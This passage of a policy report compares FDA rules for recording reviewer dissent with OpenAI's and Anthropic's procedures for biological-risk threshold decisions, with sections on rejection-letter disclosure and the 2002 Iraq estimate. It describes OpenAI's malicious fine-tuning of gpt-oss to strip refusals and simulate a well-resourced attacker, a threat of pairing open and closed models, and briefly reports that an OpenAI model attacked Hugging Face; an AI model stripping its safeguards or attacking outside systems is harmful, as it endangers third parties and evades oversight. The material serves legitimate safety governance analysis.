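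The alteration argument looks like the weakest of these, because the protection begins only when a review is final, and a reviewer who writes straight into a shared document has no earlier final review to alter. The FDA's outline for contested issues keeps the teams' views separate, so it would also answer much of the argument about a single assessment, if staff follow it. The FDA would find it harder to defend leaving out a disagreement, but outsiders would first have to learn of the omission. When Herder and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled on these arguments, and they expected a challenge only after the FDA had fully adopted the format.

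CDER also leaves out some material that exists. It began posting approval packages in about 2001, several years before the law required it, and in 2018 it decided to streamline them because of the projected workload. It does not post emails, records of telephone consultations, draft labels or the minutes of most meetings. People can request these under the Freedom of Information Act, which is how the public learned about Sarepta's emails to Woodcock. If a reviewer objects by email and gives way at the next meeting, the published file may therefore contain no record of the objection.

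### The 2024 consultation

The FDA asked for comments on the integrated review again on September 13, 2024, and published examples for Nexviazyme, Rukobia and Rezdiffra. It asked whether readers had trouble finding information, whether the new document served the same purposes as the old ones, and whether the basis for decisions was clear. Livornese reproduces no question about whether readers could tell which reviewers had disagreed. The closest was whether the issues that "concerned the review team" were understandable, which treats the team as having one set of concerns.

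Comments closed on December 12, 2024. The FDA does not appear to have announced any change to the format since then.

### Refused drugs and the release of rejection letters

The format of a review matters little to outsiders when the FDA refuses a drug, because the 2007 law covers only approvals. For a long time, the FDA kept even its complete response letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. Its regulations restricted it from revealing that an unapproved application existed.

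This left companies to describe their own rejections. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 complete response letters with the press releases that followed. The releases mentioned only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusing approval, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, an opinion column from October 2026. In 2010, an FDA task force had proposed releasing the letters, but the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, considered releasing them and decided against it. He explained afterward that the FDA lacked the staff to redact the letters, and that industry's objections were not the reason.

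In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters in a new central database. All of them concerned drugs that the agency had later approved, and most were already public in the approval packages, as Eglovitch (2025) pointed out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*.

The larger change came in September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. Companies now had to expect investors to read the letter soon after the press release. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, analysts said companies had become more forthcoming as a result, and Disc Medicine published its own letter when it announced a rejection. One of the analysts, Ritu Baral, had not yet seen the effect formally measured.

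### Is the release legal?

Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff now in private practice, thinks that publishing certain letters is "just not legal", according to BioSpace. Her objection is strongest when a company has never announced its application, because releasing the letter reveals that the application exists, which the FDA's own regulation forbids. Eva Temkin, a former lawyer for the agency, argues that the policy violates the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make rules, because the FDA reversed a long-standing position without asking for public comment, as reported in RAPS's *Expert*.

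In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request for the FDA to act, on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The petition asked the agency to stop publishing the letters. It also asked the agency to warn a company before releasing one and allow ten days for objections. The petition claimed that the FDA had left confidential details unredacted in several letters and that one of them gave competitors a "roadmap" to approval.

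Jungman's account supports part of this complaint. When she was at the FDA, officials considered letting companies review the redactions before release but decided the agency lacked the resources to negotiate over them. The agency later published without that step. She also said that an employee who disclosed confidential information could face criminal liability. But a company that could contest every redaction could delay publication until investors lost interest, and ten days would probably be too short for the FDA to settle many objections.

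The petition was not a lawsuit, and Dickos and Butler (2026) had seen no litigation from industry when they wrote *CRL Release Update* that month. The FDA nevertheless stopped posting letters in April. It confirmed the pause in July, and days later it posted 14 more letters, the oldest dated April 23. The agency did not explain the pause or the new postings. The petition and Makary's departure in May were both possible causes.

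Meanwhile, in April, Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to release information from the letters. The FDA also planned a rule to end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential commercial information, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. The proposal was due in October 2026, but RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* warned that agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years. Peter Dickos, a lawyer at Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, told BioSpace that the rule might leave open how much of a letter's content the FDA can publish. Ending the presumption would answer Jungman's objection about unannounced applications, but not necessarily the petition's complaint about trade secrets.

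*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported on November 12, 2026 that the FDA appeared to have stopped publishing its rejection letters again. If there was a pause, it was short. On November 13 the FDA rejected Summit Therapeutics' lung cancer drug ivonescimab, and it published the letter the following Tuesday. A week after the Summit decision, it rejected Capricor's deramiocel, a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for the second time. Both letters were on the FDA's website by December 2, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026).

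The agency was therefore still publishing letters in early December, at least in prominent cases. Both companies had already announced their rejections, so publishing these letters did not reveal an unknown application. The letters also don't show whether the FDA still publishes every letter, as it promised in 2025.

### What a rejection letter shows

Summit's letter, described in BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection letter reveals FDA’s deeper concerns about trial design, safety*, shows how much the public can learn from a rejection letter. Patients enrolled in China accounted for 93% of the events behind the drug's main result, and the FDA had warned Summit about this in 2023 and again in 2025. The agency called the delay in the cancer's progression "modest", treated a late survival analysis as exploratory, and recommended a new trial in several regions. Summit's announcement had stressed that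 the FDA wanted a survival benefit, but the letter also allowed another measure of clinical benefit.

Letters like this one expose disagreement between a company and the FDA, but they are not designed to show disagreement inside the agency. A reader of the Summit letter can't tell whether every reviewer agreed or whether a director overruled some who thought the result was good enough.

Capricor's first rejection, in July 2025, reportedly followed trouble inside the agency. Nicole Verdun, who ran the CBER office responsible for cell therapies, had scheduled an advisory committee on deramiocel. Vinay Prasad, then the director of CBER, cancelled it, and the agency pushed out Verdun and her deputy in June, according to BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection*. BioSpace reports that the rejection letter cited a lack of evidence that the therapy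 worked and manufacturing deficiencies. A reader couldn't learn about the cancelled meeting from those reasons. Scheduling a committee isn't a recommendation to approve, so the press reports don't establish that Verdun disagreed with the rejection. Her office's reviews might, but they are not part of the letter.

The letters therefore fill only part of the gap in research on dissent. They identify refused drugs that studies of approvals have to leave out, and the deficiencies the FDA found in each. Researchers would also need the staff reviews and the deciding official's memo to learn whether reviewers or directors had wanted the refusal.

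*With Unapproved Drug Complete Response Letters Now Public, Are Action Packages Next?* (Sutter, January 2026) raised the possibility of releasing action packages for unapproved drugs, and noted that this would be more complex than releasing the letters. A package contains far more company data, and the FDA has struggled to redact even the letters to everyone's satisfaction. The agency could start with the deciding official's memo, which has to address differing opinions and is much shorter than the full package.

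## Recorded disagreement in AI developers' biological-risk assessments

A company that builds an advanced AI model must judge whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It runs most of the tests itself, makes the decision and writes the public account. Apart from what a few new laws require, the company's own rules therefore determine whether disagreements among its assessors are recorded and whether outsiders can read them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have published their rules. OpenAI has also published three pieces of urgent outside advice that it rejected in 2025, with its reasons.

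### From test scores to a decision

A threshold determination is a developer's formal judgement on whether a model has reached a risk level defined in the developer's own policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even while developing it.

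OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find the most an attacker could get from it. In some of the biology questions, the model must work out why a laboratory procedure failed. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Staff can then add slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies by outsiders or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials measure the risk most directly, by comparing people who attempt a task with the model and people who attempt it without.

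Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a team of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for more evidence. It then makes recommendations to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, who makes the final decision. That person can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board can review and reverse the decision.

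OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so no single score determines the outcome. Assessors with the same scores can disagree about whether a test resembles real laboratory work, or whether a better-equipped attacker would get more out of the model.

Assessors can also disagree about what to compare the model with. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) defines its middle tier of biological and chemical risk as meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for the more serious of its two biological thresholds. A model can cross either threshold even if it adds little to what people can already get from other AI systems. An assessor who thought today's tools were the right comparison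 would judge the same model less dangerous.

OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. This settles some disputes in favor of caution, but assessors can still disagree about whether the evidence is good enough to rule the threshold out, which was the question with gpt-oss.

### Testing gpt-oss as an attacker would use it

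In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI can monitor and block people who use a model on its servers, but not people who run a downloaded copy, who can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore had to judge what gpt-oss could do after someone had deliberately made it more dangerous.

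OpenAI filtered some harmful material out of the training data for its gpt-oss models and taught them to refuse unsafe requests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company then worked to undo these protections by simulating an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure and a large computing budget. It trained the larger model to comply with harmful requests and to search the web, and trained it further on expert material relevant to biological risk. A separate OpenAI paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), describes this method, which the company calls malicious fine-tuning.

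OpenAI then compared the altered model with its own o3, an earlier and generally stronger model, and with other companies' open models. Four of the five biology tests had a human standard:

| Test | Human standard | Result for all models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Average human score, 40% | Above it |
| Troubleshooting published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | Median of 19 PhD scientists, 42% | Below it |
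| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80th percentile of PhD experts, 63%; experts' consensus, 80% | Above the first, below the second |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts, 36.4% | Below it |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on the choice of human standard. On the multiple-choice test, the models scored higher than four out of five PhD experts but lower than the experts' consensus, and an assessor could reasonably use either as the bar. The standards also rest on few people, since the 80th percentile of 12 experts depends on the scores of two or three of them.

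OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, even if it stayed below High. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested the altered model for OpenAI, found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available at the time, but worse than o3. OpenAI itself compared gpt-oss with two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that the release was unlikely to advance the state of the art significantly.

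The comparison made OpenAI's conclusion fairly hard to support, because on at least one test the rival models lacked web access and the extra training an attacker might give them. But OpenAI wrote the accounts of both SecureBio's finding and its own follow-up, so readers cannot tell whether SecureBio agreed that the newer models had settled the question.

### The outside review of the method

Before running these tests on gpt-oss, OpenAI tried the method on another of its models, o4-mini, and asked three outside parties to criticize the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour.

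METR (2025) published its own account in October, eleven weeks after the release. It describes a narrow assignment. OpenAI would consider recommendations only if they concerned better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities or additional tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's capabilities as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should release it. Within those limits it made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent:

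| METR's urgent request | What OpenAI did, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed problems that had inflated scores and reran every model |
| Train the altered model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added such material |
| Show how scores rise with more computing effort per question | Published this for one test |
| State the assumed attacker's money, skill and data | Defined them in the paper |
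| Separate failures caused by refusal from failures of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse |
| State clear criteria for High, and justify using ProtocolQA | Explained ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. OpenAI reports slightly more progress on some of them. It says it added plots of performance against the number of attempts for both biology and cybersecurity, while METR found them for one test, and it lists the request about criteria as carried out.

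OpenAI's and METR's totals are hard to reconcile. OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from the three reviewers, 12 of them highly urgent, and says it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. If METR made 17 of the 22 and six of the urgent 12, the other two reviewers made five recommendations but six urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged or split some requests before counting. METR also writes that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the entries in METR's table add up to eight. The request for criteria probably accounts for the difference.

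These discrepancies are small, and nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, but they make the record harder to use. OpenAI doesn't identify which reviewer made which recommendation, so outsiders can't match its list against METR's. They know that the counts conflict only because METR published its own. OpenAI also did not act on eight less urgent recommendations, and it published neither the recommendations nor its reasons, although it gave METR the reasons privately.

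### Three refusals and their reasons

OpenAI did give reasons for refusing three urgent recommendations, none of which is among METR's six.

A reviewer wanted OpenAI to let the model attempt every question in every test several times and keep the best answer, since a patient attacker could do the same. OpenAI, which had tried a similar technique in its cybersecurity tests, answered that it had already run part of this experiment and expected little gain from repeating all the tests. That is a prediction, because OpenAI did not run the full experiment, and biology is the field where the altered model came closest to a dangerous level of capability. Still, the published plots give readers some idea of how much repeated attempts help.

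Another recommendation was to leave the ProtocolQA test out of the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI rejected this, saying that the test gave a safety signal no other test did and that removing it would leave a major gap. It added that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.

Dropping ProtocolQA could have made OpenAI's assessment stricter or looser, depending on how OpenAI combines its tests. METR noted that o3 had scored above the expert standard on three of four biology evaluations, with ProtocolQA the exception. If a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as High, a model like o3 might have been rated High once ProtocolQA was dropped. If one or two strong results are enough, dropping the test removed one chance to catch a dangerous model. Readers cannot tell which is the case, because OpenAI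 has not published how it combines the tests. The change probably mattered less by the time of the release, because OpenAI had added TroubleshootingBench, where every model also fell short of the experts.

In the last recommendation that OpenAI declined, a reviewer asked it to estimate how well an attacker would score by combining two models. The attacker would put most questions to a stronger closed model, one that runs only on its developer's servers, and use gpt-oss only for those the closed model refused. OpenAI replied that the estimate would reveal little because nearly all of its tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so its closed models rarely refused the questions and left few for gpt-oss to answer.

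That is a good reason for not running the calculation, but it doesn't resolve the reviewer's concern. If tests built from harmless questions can't show how much gpt-oss would add to a closed model, OpenAI has no measurement of that risk. An assessor who thought combining the two models was the most realistic threat could accept every published score and still doubt the decision.

OpenAI's list partly serves the purpose of an FDA summary review. OpenAI had no duty to publish it and could have listed only the advice it accepted. But OpenAI, whose position prevailed, wrote both the account of each objection and the answer to it. Readers can usually check an FDA summary against the dissenter's own review, whereas OpenAI's list gives only one or two lines per objection and doesn't identify who made it.

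### The criteria that METR could not see

METR was not satisfied with OpenAI's response on the criteria for High. OpenAI had told METR that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. OpenAI then replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

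The request resembles a point that FDA reviewers have to insist on with drug companies. If a company can choose its main outcome after seeing the results, almost any trial can succeed, so the reviewers of avacopan asked when ChemoCentryx had unblinded its data. An AI developer could similarly decide after testing that a particular score did not matter. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this. Its framework requires it to set indicative thresholds beforehand, and it published one of them, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but METR had to take the rest on trust.

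METR would like developers to publish defined thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It concedes that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing, and suggests that developers could instead share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before each round of testing.

METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked it to remove a passage comparing the published paper with an earlier draft, because the company treats drafts as confidential. The passage was relevant to METR's complaint about the criteria. OpenAI could ask METR to cut part of its criticism, whereas an FDA manager may not alter a reviewer's finished memo. METR reduced the harm by telling readers about the removal and the reason for it.

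The published disagreement over gpt-oss is between OpenAI and outsiders, and it is about method. METR did not claim that the model had reached High or that OpenAI should have withheld it, because neither question was part of its assignment.

### What OpenAI has to write down

OpenAI presents the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion on gpt-oss as a single view and does not describe what individual members thought. Its rules make this likely for any model. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's "decision and reasoning", but none of the governance rules requires anyone to record a minority view. Leadership appoints the members to one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If five members thought a model had reached the High threshold and the chair disagreed, the file would have to include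 the chair's decision and reasons, but whoever wrote it could leave out the five members' argument.

An outside expert's views may be recorded more clearly than a group member's, because the group can ask independent experts for opinions, and any opinion it receives becomes part of the analysis it considers.

OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or how the company implements it, which is broad enough to cover a scientist who thinks a determination was wrong. The remedy fits that case less well, because OpenAI promises to investigate and correct noncompliance, and a determination can be wrong even when everyone followed the procedure.

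For major releases, OpenAI promises to give the public its test results, its reasons for deploying and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". An objection that leadership considered and rejected would rarely count as decisive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, the first version of the framework, gave staff and outsiders more access in some respects than the 2025 version. OpenAI promised to make reports and decisions visible to the board and inside the company, with redactions where needed, and to have qualified independent auditors check the evaluations. Under the 2025 version, employees have to request a summary, and OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. The 2023 version required the advisory group's chair to send leadership the case with a rationale, but did not require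 the chair to include a dissenting member's opinion. In both of its hypothetical scenarios, the advisory group and leadership agree and the board lets the decision stand.

OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework to these rules in May 2026, and its announcement described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Like the earlier rules, the new document doesn't require OpenAI to record disagreement, and under it OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. But the company does commit to writing a justification whenever it accepts a model's remaining risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. A dissenter who lost an argument over a biology test could ask for the justification to state which future result would prove the majority wrong. The company could then check for that result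 later, even if it never named the dissenter.

These rules may change. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI wanted to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework after one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite and linked it to Astra, a coming model that had neared the Critical level in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity prompted these plans, but a revision could also change how the advisory group handles disagreement over biology.

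Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Under the 2023 framework, the team prepared the evidence for the advisory group, so its position in the company affects how easily unwelcome findings reach decision-makers.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic's current policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use existing types of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections, first activated in May 2025, for these models. They include classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls, and measures against theft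 of the model.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the experts whose scarcity now stops most groups from developing such weapons. Anthropic asks whether the model would let a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading programs do without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

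Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold, CB-2. These judgments are compatible, at least under the current policy's wording of the threshold, because a model can save an expert team considerable time without replacing its most important member.

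Assessors could agree on everything the model did in testing and still disagree about whether that amounts to substitution. Similarly, Woodcock and Unger accepted the same dystrophin figures for eteplirsen but disagreed about the words "reasonably likely".

Anthropic acknowledges how much its assessments depend on judgement. It writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". In this third version of its policy, Anthropic has replaced fixed safety levels with a requirement for strong arguments that the risk is low. Critics have more to respond to in an argument than in a score, so it matters more to keep a record of their responses.

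### Who reads the objections at Anthropic

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, including whether they have crossed its thresholds. Company experts assess the risks and draft the report. Anthropic then asks for "comprehensive internal feedback", especially about weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and usually consults trusted outsiders too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, receive the report with the internal and any outside feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with the model.

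After approving the report, they must send it, along with the internal feedback, to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of the company's directors. This is the clearest rule on internal criticism in either company's policy. An Anthropic biologist who thinks the company has misjudged a model can expect the objection to reach people who had no part in the decision, without having to appeal. At CDER, Unger had to start a formal dispute to get his case to anyone above Woodcock.

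However, Anthropic's rule doesn't require the two officials to answer the feedback in writing, or specify whether the board and the trust get each comment as written or a summary. Anthropic may also use the feedback to improve the report, so the revised version may not show that anyone objected, as can happen in the FDA's integrated review. The board and the trust should still receive the original criticism, but the public receives the report without it.

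| | CDER | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The signatory authority | Chief executive or delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What happens to an internal objection | It goes in the administrative file | No rule for minority views in the group | It goes to the deciders, the board and the trust as feedback on the Risk Report |
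| Must the decider answer it in writing? | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| What the public gets | The reviews, if the FDA approves the drug | Test results and reasons for the decision | A redacted Risk Report |

A biologist's formal chance to object could also come months after a model goes on sale, because the feedback procedure applies to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with each new model. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks at that point, but it can do so in a system card. The policy sets out no matching feedback procedure for system cards.

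Anthropic shares the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can check the public version against it, and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Its stated reasons for redacting the public report include legal duties, trade secrets, privacy and public safety. It promises to disclose each redaction and to justify it briefly where it can. A biological assessment will probably have more redacted for public safety than the other parts of the report, because the details outsiders would need to test Anthropic's reasoning may be the same ones that could help an attacker.

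Staff can also report breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them. Like OpenAI's procedure, this one is designed for reporting rule-breaking. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, so a scientist whose view was rejected internally can still argue for it publicly, within the limits of confidentiality.

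### When outsiders review Anthropic's reports

Under the same policy, an outside reviewer can publish a disagreement on much better terms than METR had with OpenAI. The reviewer receives a Risk Report redacted only where the law requires, and Anthropic asks for a public commentary within 30 days. The commentary must state whether the reviewer disagrees with any of the report's main claims and why. It must also assess whether Anthropic's redactions are reasonable and whether any hide something material to the disagreement. Reviewers may not disclose confidential information, but Anthropic does not otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

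Neither the reviewing organization nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on companies like it. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026 along with the power to request an external review.

Unless the trust requests a review, Anthropic has to arrange one only when the Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewer would then see the biological sections along with the rest. A model coming close to the higher biological threshold, or even crossing it, would not by itself trigger a review, however many passages Anthropic had removed for safety. Anthropic aims to make external review a regular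 practice and calls its present efforts an experiment.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, welcomed the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures. That check could establish that the board received the internal feedback, but it does not assess whether the critics were right.

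For biology, an independent review depends mainly on Anthropic choosing one or the trust requesting one. The trust may request a public or private review. In a private review, an outside biologist could tell the trust that Anthropic had misjudged a model, and the public would not learn of it.

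## How dissent in AI biological-risk assessments could be kept and released later

When the FDA approves a new drug over a reviewer's written objection, the public can usually read the objection within about a month. Five rules make this possible: reviewers sign their own reviews, nobody may alter a finished review, an official who overrules one must give written reasons, approval sets a deadline for publication, and the agency may redact only certain kinds of information. An AI developer could adopt the first three on its own. The deadline and the limits on redaction are harder to adopt, because the developer would decide when to publish criticism of itself and how much of it, and would have a legitimate reason to withhold some of a biological assessment.

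### What current rules ask developers to record

The European Union comes close to asking AI companies for a record of disagreement. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before releasing it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report should cover how the company identified, analyzed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, and what external evaluators did. The overview does not list disagreement among the company's own assessors.

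According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, companies that sign the code are expected to let staff challenge risk decisions internally and to remind them regularly of the whistleblower policy. A virologist at one of these companies should therefore be able to object, but the company has no obvious duty to record the objection or send it to the AI Office. If the company did send it, the AI Office would have to keep it confidential under Article 78 of the Act.

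California relies more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety framework and a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment when they release a new model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act also protects staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. It does not require developers to record dissent, but the five-year retention rule is still useful, since Nikolov's 2021 reasons for approving avacopan became evidence in 2026.

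McCaslin and colleagues address a different weakness, arguing that published reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models often contain too little for outsiders to judge the quality of a test. Their reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), lists 28 criteria in six categories and gives examples of good reporting. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with that list. Because the standard is voluntary, even a criterion about disagreement would work only if companies chose to follow it. But better test reporting would make a dissent much more useful. If a virologist objects that a trial was too small, for example, outsiders can't judge the objection unless the public report gives the number of participants.

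### Copying the FDA's rules inside a company

Signed reviews would take a developer little effort. It could name the assessors for each model, for example a virologist, a specialist in testing and someone who studies likely attackers, and have each of them file a short assessment with a recommendation. They should file before they see the group's draft conclusion. Otherwise some may hold back, like the eteplirsen reviewer who sent no comments because Woodcock seemed to have decided already. Every assessor should also be required to write a review, because a review that was never written cannot be released later. The main difficulty is that a company may employ only one virologist, whereas an FDA statistician has a team leader and a division of other statisticians. An outside specialist might therefore have to write the second review.

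A ban on altering finished reviews does not need a statute either. The FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2002) included such a ban five years before Congress made it law. A company would have more trouble convincing outsiders that it obeys such a ban, because it controls both the review file and the reviewer's employment contract.

The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of each review on the day of the decision. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different string. The hash reveals practically nothing about the review's contents, but when the review is released, anyone can recalculate the hash to check whether the developer changed the text. Hashes can't prove that the developer filed every review, so it would also have to publish the number of assessors and what each recommended.

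The most valuable rule to copy may be that whoever overrules an assessor must give written reasons. Høeg gave none when she blocked teplizumab, and four weeks after she left, her successor could not reconstruct her reasoning. At an AI company, the chief executive usually makes the decision and may have motives that no FDA official would have, such as pressure from a rival's coming release. Executives could leave these motives out of the memo, but they would then have to defend the decision on the reasons they gave.

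The FDA's deadline for publishing its reviews starts when it approves a drug, which the company can't keep quiet because it wants to sell the drug. The natural equivalent for an AI model is its release. But developers can use a model internally for months, or never release it, and a dissent about such a model would stay hidden, like the reviews of a refused drug, because nothing would start the deadline. A longer deadline could start with the threshold determination. A year would usually be enough to avoid exposing an unannounced product.

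A fixed release date suits only part of a biological assessment. The claim that a particular model can coach a novice through a procedure loses most of its danger once better models are widely available, but a description of the procedure may be just as dangerous in twenty years. The most hazardous pages therefore need a date for reconsidering whether to release them, with no guarantee of release.

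The FDA comparison is weakest on redaction. The FDA staff who redact a drug company's secrets don't work for that company. An AI developer would be redacting an objection to its own decision, and even an honest developer could too easily judge an embarrassing page to be hazardous. American intelligence officials faced a similar conflict of interest in 2002, when they prepared a public version of a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons.

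### How the Iraq estimate lost its dissents

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a subject. The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate on Iraq, known as the white paper, a week before lawmakers were to vote on the use of force (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The classified version recorded several disagreements. Most agencies believed Iraq had restarted its nuclear program after inspectors left in 1998, but the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" for a comprehensive effort, according to a Carnegie Endowment table.

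The Senate Intelligence Committee later compared the two versions, and Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reported what it found:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred metric tons; no mention of the thin evidence |
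| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological weapons, but Air Force intelligence disagreed in a footnote | No sign of the Air Force's disagreement |
| Delivery of biological agents | Bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. homeland" |
| Degree of certainty | "We judge", "we assess" | Plain statements of fact |

The footnote came from the agency mainly responsible for technical analysis of drones. President Bush cited the threat from Iraqi drones in a televised speech that month, and Secretary of State Powell discussed them at the United Nations in February 2003. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr 2004), the committee eventually found that the estimate's main judgments were overstated or not supported by the underlying intelligence. A public summary that kept the caveats would therefore have been more accurate, though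 still wrong in places.

Officials told committee staff that they had removed phrases such as "we assess" for style, because the white paper was supposed to speak for the whole government. The two senior officials the committee asked could not say who had added the words about the homeland. Neither answer involved protecting a secret.

The classified estimate preserved the dissents, but other people wrote the public version in a hurry and left them out. The public version could probably have said that Air Force intelligence disagreed about the drones without revealing any source or method. A developer's system card could lose dissent in the same way, because whoever condenses a long internal assessment for the public has every reason to present one clear view. The simplest protection is to let dissenters write or approve the sentences about their own objections.

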